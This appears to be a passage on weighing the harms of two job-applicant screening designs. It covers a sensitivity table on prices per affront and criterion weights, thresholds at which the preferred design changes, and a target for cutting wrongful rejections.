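| Price per affront, €20 to €320 | Every euro amount equally likely | 70% |
| Price per affront, €20 to €320 | Every doubling equally likely | 38% |
| Weights on three criteria | Every combination equally likely | 75% |
| Weights with dignity and group gap merged | Every combination equally likely | 50% |

Hellsten and colleagues warn that combining several scores into one can produce substantially different priorities depending on the weights. A combined score therefore brings back the problem that led analysts to use several methods.

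The employer could more usefully publish the original table of harms and the points at which its choice changes. It would choose A if, leaving out the group gap, it valued an affront at less than €111, or if it gave economic loss more than half of the weight. The employer could then state which side of each point it is on and why, so that applicants who disagreed would know what to challenge. Writing down its prices and weights before seeing the results would also make them harder to adjust to suit the cheaper design.

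The employer can use the same calculation to set a target for improving B. If better human review cut wrongful rejections from 600 to below 272, B would do less harm than A even at €20 per affront. A manager who thought slight affronts never add up could still prefer A, but the disagreement would then be about fewer than 72 extra wrongful rejections a year instead of 400.
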